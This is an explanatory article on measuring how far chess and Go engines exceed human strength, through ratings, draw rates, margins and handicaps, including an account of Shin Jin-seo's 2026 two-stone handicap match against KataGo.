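# How far beyond human level game-playing AI can go: ratings, margins of victory and handicaps as measures

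## What it means to be stronger than any human, and how strength is measured

A game-playing program, or engine, is superhuman if it reliably beats the best human players under the normal rules. Engines are now superhuman in both chess and Go. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, three draws and one loss. By 2015 the best humans had no realistic chance against an engine on a smartphone, according to *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis on an engine that learned chess by playing itself. Engines took longer to beat the best players at Go. In the early 2000s there was a cash prize for a program that could beat a top player, but Holden (2005), in *Solving problems by search III*, told Cambridge students that nobody was anywhere near winning it. A program beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

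Once an engine beats the best humans almost every time, games against humans are of little use for measuring its strength. Suppose engine A loses to the world champion once in a thousand games and engine B once in a million. In a twenty-game match against the champion, each would almost certainly win 20–0. The two results would be identical even if B could beat A in nearly every game.

People use four other measures to see how far engines have gone beyond human level: ratings calculated from games between engines, the margin of victory, the handicap an engine can give and still break even, and the number of errors it makes compared with perfect play. Each uses a different standard of comparison, and each can reach a point where it no longer distinguishes stronger engines from weaker ones. Perfect play comes first here because it sets the upper limit on strength.

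### Perfect play

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to work through by hand. Two players take turns to mark a three-by-three grid, X first, and whoever gets three marks in a line wins. Suppose six moves have gone by, it is X's turn, and the grid looks like this:

| X | X | |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | |
| X | O | |

Only the right-hand column is empty, so X has three possible moves. Taking the top square completes the top row and wins, which scores +1. Taking the bottom square lets O complete the middle row and win, which scores −1. If X takes the middle square, O takes the top, because taking the bottom would let X complete the top row. X then fills the last square and the game is a draw, which scores 0. X will choose the move worth +1, so the position is a win for X.

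The same procedure works from any position. It labels every finished game with its result, then works back one move at a time. A position where X is to move gets the label that is best for X among the positions that can follow, and a position where O is to move gets the one that is worst for X. According to Lai, there are at most 362,880 lines of play (nine squares for the first move, eight for the second and so on), so a computer gets back to the empty grid at once. The label there is 0, a draw. This is the game-theoretic value, the result when neither side makes a mistake. A mistake is a move that makes the value worse for the player who makes it, and perfect play is play without mistakes. In a game with a score, the value can be a number of points.

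Chess has a value too. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *Game Theory*, prove that exactly one of three things is true: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The proof requires a game that must end, has no dice or shuffled cards, and lets both players see every move. Nobody has yet established which of the three holds for chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, thought the games of human masters pointed to a draw. He also estimated that the full calculation would cover about 10^120 lines of play, so a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

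If a game's value is a draw, two perfect players will draw every time, because each can guarantee at least a draw whatever the other does. If the value were a win for White, White would win every game, and a match with alternating colours would still end level. Shannon imagined two perfect players, Mr. A and Mr. B, who sit down, look over the pieces, and immediately either agree a draw or see one of them resign. An engine that scores 50% against a perfect player over a match with alternating colours cannot score higher against that opponent, however much faster its hardware gets.

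A perfect player might still have something to gain against weaker opponents. In noughts and crosses, every opening move is perfect, because it keeps the draw. After a corner opening, O's only safe reply is the centre, so a beginner who replies at random goes wrong seven times in eight. After a centre opening, any of the four corners is safe, and the same beginner goes wrong only half the time. Exploiting an opponent goes further, by choosing whatever scores best against a particular fallible player, even at some risk against a perfect one. Lai describes a chess example, a move that gives the better position unless the opponent finds one extremely complicated reply. Programmers mostly avoid building engines that gamble like this, and almost all chess engines choose their moves as if the opponent will make no mistake that the engine itself can see. So a perfect player need not be the one that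 wins most often against humans, and a player's measured strength can depend on its opponents.

### Ratings

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system that chess federations now use. It converts scores into differences between numbers. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

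expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated D Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). For D = 100, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or about 0.64. It rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for D = 400 and to 1/1.01, or about 0.99, for D = 800.

| Rating lead (D) | Expected score | Points dropped per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 500 |
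| 100 | 0.640 | 360 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 91 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1 |

In terms of odds, the formula means that a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) derive it roughly by taking each player's separate odds of success, dividing one by the other to get the odds when they meet, and then taking the logarithm, which turns the division into subtraction.

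Ratings are useful beyond the human range because they can compare players who have never met, through opponents they have in common. Suppose engine A scores ten points for every one it drops against the world champion, and a later engine B does the same against A. B is then 800 rating points above the champion, although each of the two comparisons rests on a score well short of 100%. This method assumes that strength is a single number and that only differences in it matter. The assumption would fail for an engine with a peculiar weakness that one particular opponent can exploit.

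Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), calls its scale arbitrary in its regulations. In March 2024 it raised the ratings of all players between 1000 and 2000 to correct a distortion among weaker players, so someone rated 1500 moved to 1700 without playing any better. Ratings on the website Chess.com run more than 200 points higher than FIDE's, according to the University at Buffalo notes. The same notes put the best engines above 3600 and only four living humans above 2800, a gap of about 800 points. That gap is meaningful only to the extent that games connect the engines' pool to the human one. Ratings measure players against each other, so if all players improve together, their ratings may not change.

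What about an engine that wins every game? Turn the formula round to get the lead from the score s:

D = 400 × log10(s/(1 − s))

At s = 1 this divides by zero, so no finite lead corresponds to a perfect score. FIDE calls the difference "necessarily indeterminate" in that case and enters 800 as a convention. Ismail (2023), in *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts*, shows that under this convention one win out of one, three out of three and five out of five against opponents with an average rating of 2700 all give a performance rating of 3500. Ismail proposes instead the rating at which a clean sweep would have a 75% chance of happening, which gives 2891, 3099 and 3191. That is more sensible, but the number now grows with the length of the winning run even if the engine doesn't change. A 100–0 result would give about 3716. A perfect score supports only a loose lower bound.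 If we ignore draws, an engine with an 800-point lead has a 37% chance of winning a hundred games in a row and one with a 1,200-point lead has a 90% chance, so a 100–0 result doesn't easily distinguish them.

At rating gaps as large as those between engines and humans, the expected score also depends partly on the choice of curve. FIDE uses printed tables based on the normal distribution, which differs slightly from the formula's curve. An older page of its handbook, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables. The two are close for ordinary games. At a lead of 400 points, the current table gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.92, and the formula gives 0.909. Beyond 735 points, though, the table rounds the expected score to 1.00, while the formula still gives the weaker player about one point in a hundred at a gap of 800.

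### Margins and handicaps

When a player wins too easily for wins alone to measure its strength, we can look at its margin of victory. Go suits this measure well because it is scored in points. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent surrounds and removes them. At the end, each player scores roughly one point for every crossing they have surrounded (some rule sets also count the stones on the board), and the higher total wins. Moving first is generally worth five to seven points, so White receives compensation points called komi, set at 6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules, with the half point preventing ties.

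The margin of victory is measured in points in Go and in money in poker. It is a good measure of strength only if the players are trying to maximise it. In Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty, so an engine built to maximise its chance of winning will give up twenty points for a slightly safer win. Its margins will then understate how much stronger it is than its opponent. Chess has no such score. A player wins by attacking the enemy king and leaving it no escape, and the win counts the same whether the player is ahead by a pawn or a queen.

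A handicap, which is an advantage given to the weaker side before play starts, gets around this by bringing results back towards 50%, where they are most informative. An extra 100 rating points raise the expected score by 14 percentage points when the players are otherwise even, but by less than half a point when the stronger player already leads by 800. The handicap at which two players each score 50% is their break-even handicap, and its size measures the gap in strength between them.

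Go players routinely use handicaps. In the mildest, the weaker player takes Black and White gets no komi, or only the half point that breaks ties. For larger handicaps, Black begins with two or more handicap stones already on the board. In chess, the stronger side gives piece odds by starting without one or more of its pieces. By the traditional values that Shannon lists, a queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, so starting without a knight is like starting three pawns down. Shannon stressed that these values are rules of thumb with only "a kind of statistical validity", and the steps between a pawn, a knight, a rook and a queen are coarse.

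A fair handicap needs steps that mean the same thing wherever they are used, which is hard to guarantee. Three stones between two amateurs may not represent the same difference in skill as three stones between a professional and an engine. A large handicap also changes how the stronger side has to play. A chess engine without its queen almost certainly starts in a lost position, where no move can make the value any worse. Every legal move therefore counts as perfect, so perfect play is no guide to choosing among them. The engine has to exploit its opponent's weaknesses by setting problems the opponent is likely to get wrong, and few programmers have built engines to do that. A disappointing result at queen odds could mean that the gap in strength is small, or only that the engine is bad at setting such problems.

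### Errors against perfect play

If we know the correct result of every position in a game, we can measure a player's strength without comparing them with other players, by counting the moves that made their result worse. Nim, in which players take matches from several piles, is a simple example. Shannon gives the rule that if the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is losing. Anyone with that rule can check every move in a game of Nim. Unlike a rating, the count of mistakes has a real zero.

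Nobody has such a rule for a full chessboard, so analysts judge moves by a strong engine's assessments instead. The University at Buffalo notes list several measures based on this approach, including the share of moves that match the engine's first choice and average centipawn loss, which is the average drop in the engine's assessment after each move, in hundredths of a pawn. The approach works well for human players. In games from 2010 to 2019, a scaled version of the loss fell in almost a straight line as players' ratings rose, and the line accounted for about 98.6% of the variation between rating groups.

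It is less clear what centipawns measure near the top level of play. The true value of a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so to a perfect player, as Shannon put it, "a smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one". A move that an engine scores as a thirty-centipawn loss may leave the true value unchanged, while a five-centipawn loss may give up a win. Centipawn loss also fails as a measure when the player is stronger than the engine evaluating the moves, because the player's improvements are then counted as errors. According to the Buffalo notes, their measures can extend to computers only as far as the benchmark engine can resolve the differences.

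## Rating lists and matches between engines

The best chess engine passed the highest human rating about twenty years ago, and engines have kept gaining rating points since. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, starts with the Bernstein program, which played at about 800, the level of a human beginner, in 1957. That rating is rough because it comes from a graph without sources. In 2006 the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the engine Rybka 1.2 at 2902. The human record was then Garry Kasparov's 2851, which Magnus Carlsen later raised to 2882. Engines therefore took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman. AI Impacts says they took about 11 more years to reach their best level as of July 2020, although that date is 14 years after 2006.

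Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts programs above beginner level by 1987 and at superhuman level in 2017, with 3 years of further progress by 2020. The figures for progress beyond human level only show how long engines had been improving when the two pages appeared. By December 2026 they were 20 years for chess and 9 for Go.

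The top chess engine on the Swedish SSDF rating list was rated 3558 in July 2020. The list's first rating above 3600 appeared in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), where Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing itself, had 3610 after 297 games. CCRL (2026), a group of testers whose blitz list draws on nearly two million games between 2,782 programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May. Stefan Pohl (2026) rated a development version of Stockfish at 3920 on 5 December. He tests mostly versions of Stockfish, on two notebook computers, and allows each side thirty minutes plus five seconds a move.

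| Date | List | Top engine | Rating | Lead over 2882 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Swedish | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 20 |
| July 2020 | Swedish | not named | 3558 | 676 |
| May 2023 | Swedish | Leela 0.29.0 | 3610 | 728 |
| May 2026 | CCRL blitz | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 910 |
| December 2026 | Pohl | Stockfish (development version) | 3920 | 1,038 |

The five rows should not be joined into one curve, because each list has its own opponents, hardware, time control and openings. The same engine can get quite different ratings on different lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reported Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one CCRL list and at 3829 on another. Both lists cover variants of chess that shuffle the pieces on the back row.

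Ratings are safer to compare within a single list than across lists. On CCRL's blitz list, Rybka 4.1, which testers were already running in 2011, is rated 3212, and Houdini 6, from the family that reached a championship final in 2018, is rated 3520. Stockfish 17.1 is about 580 points ahead of Rybka and 270 ahead of Houdini. Some of that lead comes from hardware, because CCRL ran Stockfish on eight processor cores and the two older engines on four, but most of it presumably comes from better software.

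### How engine ratings connect to human ones

Game results determine only the differences between ratings, so whoever runs an engine list has to choose a starting number. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates the other engines' ratings from there. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines have had no "realistic" human rating since they became superhuman. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*, the manual for a commercial chess program, also notes that engine ratings come purely from games between computers.

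Aligning the two scales would take many games, under normal conditions, between humans and engines with known ratings. Few such games exist, and most are old. In 2019 a programmer writing as xr_a_y asked, in *CCRL scaling versus human player*, whether strong players would play mid-strength engines for this purpose. The replies offered little evidence. Larry Kaufman, of the Komodo engine, cited nine games that Junior 5 played against top players in 1998, with a result worth a rating of about 2700, and a handful of matches between 2003 and 2006. In the last of these, Deep Fritz 10 beat Vladimir Kramnik, who could look at the engine's opening book during the games and had practised against a copy of the engine for months.

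From these results, Kaufman judged that an engine rated 2700 on CCRL's list would have a FIDE rating above 2800. Another contributor cited a chess computer rated 2075 on a list based on human tournaments but only about 1575 on CCRL's. This evidence suggests that CCRL ratings are too low, at least in the human range.

The distances on it may be too long, however. Kai Laskos, in the same thread, offered a rule of thumb for converting CCRL ratings into FIDE ones:

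human rating = 2800 − 0.7 × (2800 − engine rating)

An engine rated 2300 would then play like a human rated 2450. The factor of 0.7 means a gap of 100 points between two engines shrinks to about 70 when they play humans. Kaufman agreed in general but preferred about 0.85 for CCRL's slower list, because the software that calculates those ratings already compresses them.

The rule came from engines below 2800, and extending it upwards is a guess. If it did hold there, Stockfish's 3792 would correspond to about 3490, and its lead over the human record of 2882 would be about 610 points instead of 910. Its expected score against a player rated 2882 would be 97% with the smaller lead and 99.5% with the larger. Telling which was right would take a match of a hundred games or more against the world champion.

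Engines and humans can be compared by thinking time, without a common rating scale. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that Stockfish 11, on a four-core processor, would be level with the human champion if the champion had classical time and the engine had a thousandth of that. The estimate did not come from a match.

### Why draws shrink rating gaps

On the Swedish list, the top rating rose by about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, and by about 18 a year from 2020 to May 2023. Engines may have been nearing a limit on how much they could improve, but the same slowdown would appear if they kept improving at the old rate and drew more of their games, because a draw moves both players' scores towards 50%.

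Stronger engines draw more of their games. In the forum thread *CCRL draw percentage?*, begun by clumma, Dan Cooper sorted games between four-processor engines by year and found that evenly matched engines drew 47% of the time in 2007 and 58% in 2012. By May 2026, the six highest-rated engines on CCRL's blitz list were drawing between 75% and 90% of their games, even though their opponents were weaker on average. Engines rated near 2600 on the same list drew only about a quarter of theirs.

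Frequent draws are also a problem in human chess. According to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess’s rating stalemate* (2026), elite grandmasters draw more than 70% of their games. The figure is about 95% in correspondence chess, where players increasingly rely on engines to plan their moves.

To see what this does to ratings, take an engine that wins three games for every one it loses, and vary only the share of draws:

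| Games drawn | Score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 191 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 75% | 56.3% | 44 |
| 90% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 95% | 51.3% | 9 |

The engine still wins the same share of decisive games, but its lead falls from 191 points to 9. Even an engine that never lost would have only a small lead if it drew most of its games. If it drew 80% and won the rest, it would score 60%, a lead of 70 points. If it drew 95%, its lead would be 17 points. Ratings near the top of a list can therefore level off while the engines are still improving.

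Stockfish's own releases show something like this. Its developers count game pairs, in which two engines play the same opening twice with colours reversed. Version 12 won at least ten times as many pairs as it lost against version 11, and Doggers put the gain at about 130 Elo in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. For version 16, in 2023, the Stockfish team reported up to twelve times as many pairs won as lost, but a gain of only up to 50 Elo. If each pair won consisted of a win and a draw, those figures imply that about one pair in eight was tied in the version 12 test and about two in three in the version 16 test. The comparison is rough because the tests may have used different openings and thinking times.

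Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19, released seven months later, gained up to 44 Elo and won a little over three times as many pairs as it lost. The Elo gains from version 16 onwards look about equal, but the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost has fallen a long way. Which measure is the better guide depends on how the openings affected the number of level pairs, and that can't be determined from the announcements.

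One remedy is to leave draws out of the rating. The forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* calls this WILO, for wins and losses only. Two engines replay a drawn game until one of them wins. Every row in the table above would then show 191 points. The drawback is that a given ratio of wins to losses produces the same rating gap whether one game in a hundred is decisive or all of them are, so an engine that almost never beats its rival can be rated far above it.

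Mark Glickman, a Harvard statistician, designed a rating system in which the chance of a draw depends on how strong the players are. Older systems had no way to predict that strong players would draw more often than weak ones. In Glickman's system, a draw is the expected result between two strong players, and how often players draw is itself some evidence of their strength. The International Correspondence Chess Federation commissioned the work in 2021 and adopted the system two years later. According to Glickman, it predicts draws much better. But when only one game in twenty has a winner, it still takes a great many games to tell which of two players is stronger.

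### Unbalanced openings and the championship finals

Organisers can also reduce draws by changing the starting positions. CCRL uses balanced openings. Graham Banks, one of its testers, explained in a thread begun by Barua (2024), *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, that the top engines search so deeply that they struggle to beat each other from these openings, so they draw often and their ratings bunch together. Pohl instead starts games from positions that heavily favour White. In 39,000 test games, White won 36.5%, Black won 41 games, and 63.4% were draws.

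These openings sit near the line between a draw and a win for White. From a balanced position, a small inaccuracy usually leaves the game a theoretical draw. Near the line, the same inaccuracy can turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. Each engine plays both sides of every opening, so neither gains from White's advantage, and the better engine comes out ahead by winning as White and drawing as Black. On Pohl's list, Stockfish rose 94 points in a little over three years, from 3811 for version 16 to 3905 for version 19. That is about 30 points a year, a faster rate than the Swedish list showed between 2020 and 2023, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the choice of openings affects the size of rating differences.

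The Top Chess Engine Championship, or TCEC, also uses uneven openings. Its final is a hundred-game match on powerful hardware, with two hours per side plus twelve seconds a move. In April 2026 Stockfish won the season 29 final by 59 to 41 against Reckless, a newcomer that took Leela's usual place. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of every final Stockfish has won. The table gives a selection, with the Elo lead that each score implies.

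| Season | Runner-up | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (2016) | Houdini | 17 | 75 | 8 | 31 |
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| 18 (2020) | Leela | 23 | 61 | 16 | 24 |
| 22 (2022) | KomodoDragon | 28 | 63 | 9 | 67 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 14 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 53 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 63 |

Draws fell from 81 to 36 while the engines improved greatly. Stronger engines should draw more from the same positions, so the organisers most likely chose sharper openings. Those openings also explain why Stockfish lost 23 games in a match it won easily. Both engines often win when they have the favourable side, and these wins cancel out.

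The openings can also affect the margin. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a game-by-game account of the 2020 final, describes a match between Stockfish and Leela that was still level at game 51. As the openings became more unbalanced, Stockfish turned superior positions into wins at a higher rate than Leela, and it won the match 54.5 to 45.5.

Two engines can also both improve without much change in the score of a final between them. A contributor to *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a thread begun by Uski (2026), collected the losing finalists' scores. Leela scored 46.5 against Stockfish in season 18 and 42.5 in season 28, five years later. Version 12 alone made Stockfish about 130 Elo stronger during that time, but the gap between the two engines grew by only about 30 Elo, so Leela must have improved nearly as fast.

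### Go ratings and the effect of self-play

Go has almost no draws, because komi normally includes half a point, so ratings there don't shrink in this way, and the published gaps are correspondingly large. AlphaGo Lee, the version of DeepMind's program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, lost 100–0 the following year to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from the rules and three days of games against itself. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of more than 4,000 at that point, and an expanded version almost 5,200 after 40 days. Ke Jie, the best human player, was rated about 3,700.

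The 100–0 score shows only that the gap was probably more than about 600 points. Grace records that in a later match, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May 2017. That score corresponds to a lead of about 360 points, which would put the May version at roughly 4,800 on the same scale.

Grace uses the 89 wins to argue that Go programs were superhuman by the end of 2017. The May version's win over Ke Jie in a three-game match does not prove that it was the stronger player. But if it would have won more than 11% of games against him, the October version should win more than half. The arithmetic is sound if strength is a single number that carries over from one opponent to another. AlphaGo Zero's rating is about 1,500 points above Ke Jie's, so Ke Jie would score about one point in 5,600 games. Nobody could check that figure directly, and it depends on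 a few games against humans and many games between related programs.

Games between related programs tend to exaggerate progress. An engine and its predecessor evaluate most positions similarly, so the results of their games depend on the few things the newer one has learned. Many of those improvements are never used against an unrelated opponent, which makes different mistakes. The newer engine may also have learned to exploit habits found only in its own family. Developers also often keep a change because it won games against the previous version, which favours changes that work well against that particular opponent.

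The excess adds up from one version to the next. Suppose developers update an engine ten times, and each new version scores 64% against the one before, a gain of 100 rating points. The last version is then rated 1,000 points above the original, and should score about 997 out of 1,000 in games against an opponent as strong as the original. If only 70% of each gain carries over to other opponents, as Laskos suggested for chess engines playing humans, the real lead is 700 points and the engine should score about 983, though in a short match it would look unbeatable either way.

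The World Economic Forum article called AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best human "far bigger" than the lead in chess, which it put at about 600 points. The difference between a 1,500-point lead in Go and a 600-point lead in chess may owe as much to the two games' scoring as to the programs' skill. Draws limit rating gaps in chess but not in Go, and AlphaGo Zero's rating came largely from games within one family of programs.

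KataGo, an open-source engine that also learns by self-play, has taken the progress in Go further. Its training continues, and in 2026 it added transformer networks, the design behind large language models. The project rates new networks by their games against other KataGo networks, so the ratings can't be compared directly with AlphaGo Zero's, and DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero for others to play. Games against professionals given handicap stones and against programs trained to find its weaknesses provide a separate check on KataGo's strength. Some of those programs have beaten it.

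## Handicap matches in Go

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. With two handicap stones in each game, he lost the first and won the other two. If two stones is close to the break-even handicap, KataGo's lead over the best human is much smaller than the ratings of self-taught Go programs suggest.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

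Shin had an advantage in time as well as stones. He had five hours for each game, followed by a 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to make every move within 20 seconds, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Yonhap news agency. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020. It could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), so it had at most about 48 minutes of computing time in a game of 290 moves.

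Shin began each game about 18.5 points ahead, according to an engine's estimate. Subtracting his final margin from 18.5 gives the points KataGo gained during the game, which is roughly how much it would have won by without the handicap.

| Game | Moves | Result | Points KataGo made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | more than 18.5 |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

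In the first game, KataGo opened with moves Shin did not expect. His estimated chance of winning started at 99%, began to fall after move 70, and had dropped below KataGo's by move 102. He resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*).

For the second game Shin changed his plan and steered into a very long joseki, a corner sequence that experts have studied and consider about even for both sides. It lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board. In a known sequence the weaker player can avoid mistakes by remembering the right moves, and a filled corner leaves less room for fighting later.

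This helps because it leaves fewer moves on which to lose points. Shin made about 145 moves in that game, so with a head start of 18.5 points he could lose an average of up to 0.13 points per move to KataGo and still win. If he lost nothing in the corner sequence, he could lose up to 0.16 points on each of the remaining 119 or so moves. He actually lost about 0.12.

The game was still close. Shin attacked a large group of white stones in the centre. After a cut at move 160, his lead grew from six points to eight, but the position became more complicated and his estimated chance of winning slipped from 99% to 98%. It later fell to 89% when KataGo counterattacked. Shin said afterwards that for a while he had thought he was going to lose.

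The third game had no comparable fight. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a contest over territory, which fit Shin's stated plan to avoid battles and take secure points. Around move 80 he attacked, then turned a large area from the top of the board to the centre into territory. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) also credits the strategy of playing for territory. In 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), Shin said he had stopped imitating AI and played his own Go. He would like to try a less favourable handicap next time.

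Some accounts left the handicap unclear. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* opens by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but amateurs had already beaten it in even games by attacking known weaknesses. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more precisely calls Shin the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap.

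Three games are too few to estimate Shin's true chance of winning at this handicap with much precision. His two wins give the usual 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99%. A player who wins 9.4% of the time would win at least two games out of three only 2.5% of the time, and a player who wins 99.2% of the time would lose at least one only 2.5% of the time. Shin with two stones could therefore be anywhere from about 390 Elo points weaker than KataGo to about 830 points stronger. Even an evenly split hundred-game match would leave an interval of about 40% to 60%.

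Shin's chance of winning may also have been higher in the last two games than in the first, because he learned from his defeat and came back with a better plan while KataGo's network stayed the same. However, KataGo had previously dominated professionals at two stones, according to the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as cited by 观察者网. Many people in the Go world thought that a single win for Shin would be a success. It therefore seems most likely that two stones give Shin a roughly even chance under these conditions and are too few for most other professionals.

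### What a stone is worth in points

The value of a handicap stone follows from the value of moving first, *k*, which equals fair komi and lies between five and seven points. Early in the game, we can count each stone on the board as worth 2*k* to its owner, and the right to play next as worth *k*. On an empty board with Black to play, Black is then ahead by *k*. After Black's first move, Black has one stone but White has the turn, so Black's lead is 2*k* − *k* = *k*, which is unchanged, as it should be if the move was good.

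In a handicap game, Black starts with *n* stones on the board and White moves first. Black's lead before any komi is

lead = 2*nk* − *k* = (2*n* − 1)*k*

A two-stone handicap is worth 3*k* points. If *k* is 6.5, that is 19.5 points, or 19 after subtracting the half point White usually gets to prevent ties. The match reports give 18.5, which is close. 羊城晚报 puts the two stones at about 17 points, which would make *k* a little under 6. Both figures are within the uncertainty about *k*.

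Each additional stone is worth about 13 points, but the first stone of a handicap is worth only half as much, because a one-stone handicap means that Black moves first without giving White komi. A two-stone handicap is therefore worth one and a half stones, and a four-stone handicap is worth three and a half, or about 45 points. This estimate gets less reliable as the number of stones grows, because stones that work together can be worth more than they are separately.

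In *go lives*, the game designer Frank Lantz calls the handicap in the Shin match "only a slight advantage" and equates it with about one extra move. The stones do give Black one extra move, since Black would have moved first anyway, but Lantz leaves out the missing komi, which is worth another half move. The advantage is also not slight at this level. If an engine played both sides from the starting position, its estimate of Black's chance of winning would be at least 99%.

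Komi can also adjust a handicap in steps smaller than one stone. Two stones with a komi of 6.5 points would give Black a lead of about 13 points, and each point of komi would shift the handicap by a thirteenth of a stone. If komi rose after each human win and fell after each loss, it would settle near the break-even point over a series of games. Nobody has yet organised such a series between a leading engine and a leading professional with enough games to support a firm conclusion.

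### Handicaps since 2008

Before AlphaGo, programs needed handicap stones to beat professionals. In 2008 MoGo, running on a Dutch supercomputer, received nine stones from the professional Kim Myungwan and won. By 2012 four stones were enough for the program Zen to beat Takemiya Masaki, a former world champion. Crazy Stone, a French program, beat Ishida Yoshio in 2013 and Yoda Norimoto in 2014, also with four stones.

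| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | program takes 9 | program won |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun | program takes 7 | program won |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | program takes 5, then 4 | program won both |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio | program takes 4 | program won |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | program takes 4 | program won |
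| 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | none | program won 4–1 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | none | program won 3–0 |
| 2018 | Fine Art | Ke Jie | program gives 2 | program won |
| 2019 | HanDol | Lee Sedol | program gives 2, with komi | one win each |
| 2026 | KataGo | Shin Jin-seo | program gives 2 | Shin won 2–1 |

A single result shows only whether a handicap was probably too large or too small to make the game even. Crazy Stone's two wins suggest that it needed no more than about four stones against those opponents, who were past their best years. In games reported in DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones and still won 77% of the time, so the late 2015 version was a little over four stones stronger. That put it at roughly professional level, which agrees with its 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui, in October that year.

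In May 2017, during the match with Ke Jie, DeepMind said that the current AlphaGo was three stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind then explained that this figure came from games between versions of AlphaGo and did not carry over to games against humans, so it does not show that AlphaGo could give a top professional three stones. Self-play ratings exaggerate progress in the same way. AlphaGo never played a handicap match against a professional, so nobody learned how many stones it could give.

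Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, produced the first well-known result pointing the other way. In January 2018 it gave Ke Jie two stones in an online game and won after only 77 moves. One online game is weak evidence, but a professional who could win well over half of such games with two stones should rarely lose that quickly.

HanDol, from the Korean company NHN, did less well in December 2019 against Lee Sedol, who had just retired. In the first game Lee took two stones but gave White 7.5 points of komi, which by the formula above left him a real advantage of about 12 points. HanDol blundered in a fight and resigned after 92 moves. It won the second game, which was even, and the third, which was at the original handicap. NHN had prepared the program for handicap play only shortly before the match, so the blunder may have had more to do with training than with the difference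 in strength between HanDol and Lee.

The series shows a rapid rise and then a plateau. Programs received four stones from professionals in 2014 and gave two in 2018, a change of about 65 points in four years. Eight and a half years after Fine Art's win, two stones is still the handicap for an official contest between the best engine and the best human, even though KataGo's ratings kept rising for most of that time.

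Human progress explains some of the plateau. Professionals now study with engines every day, and Shin is a stronger player than Lee or Ke was when they faced AlphaGo. If an engine and the best human both improved by half a stone, the handicap between them would not change. Engines have also reportedly beaten professionals at three and even four stones in informal games on Go servers. These games are mostly fast, which hurts humans more than engines, and the reports seldom include full records, so it is hard to know how many games the professionals won.

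### From stones to Elo

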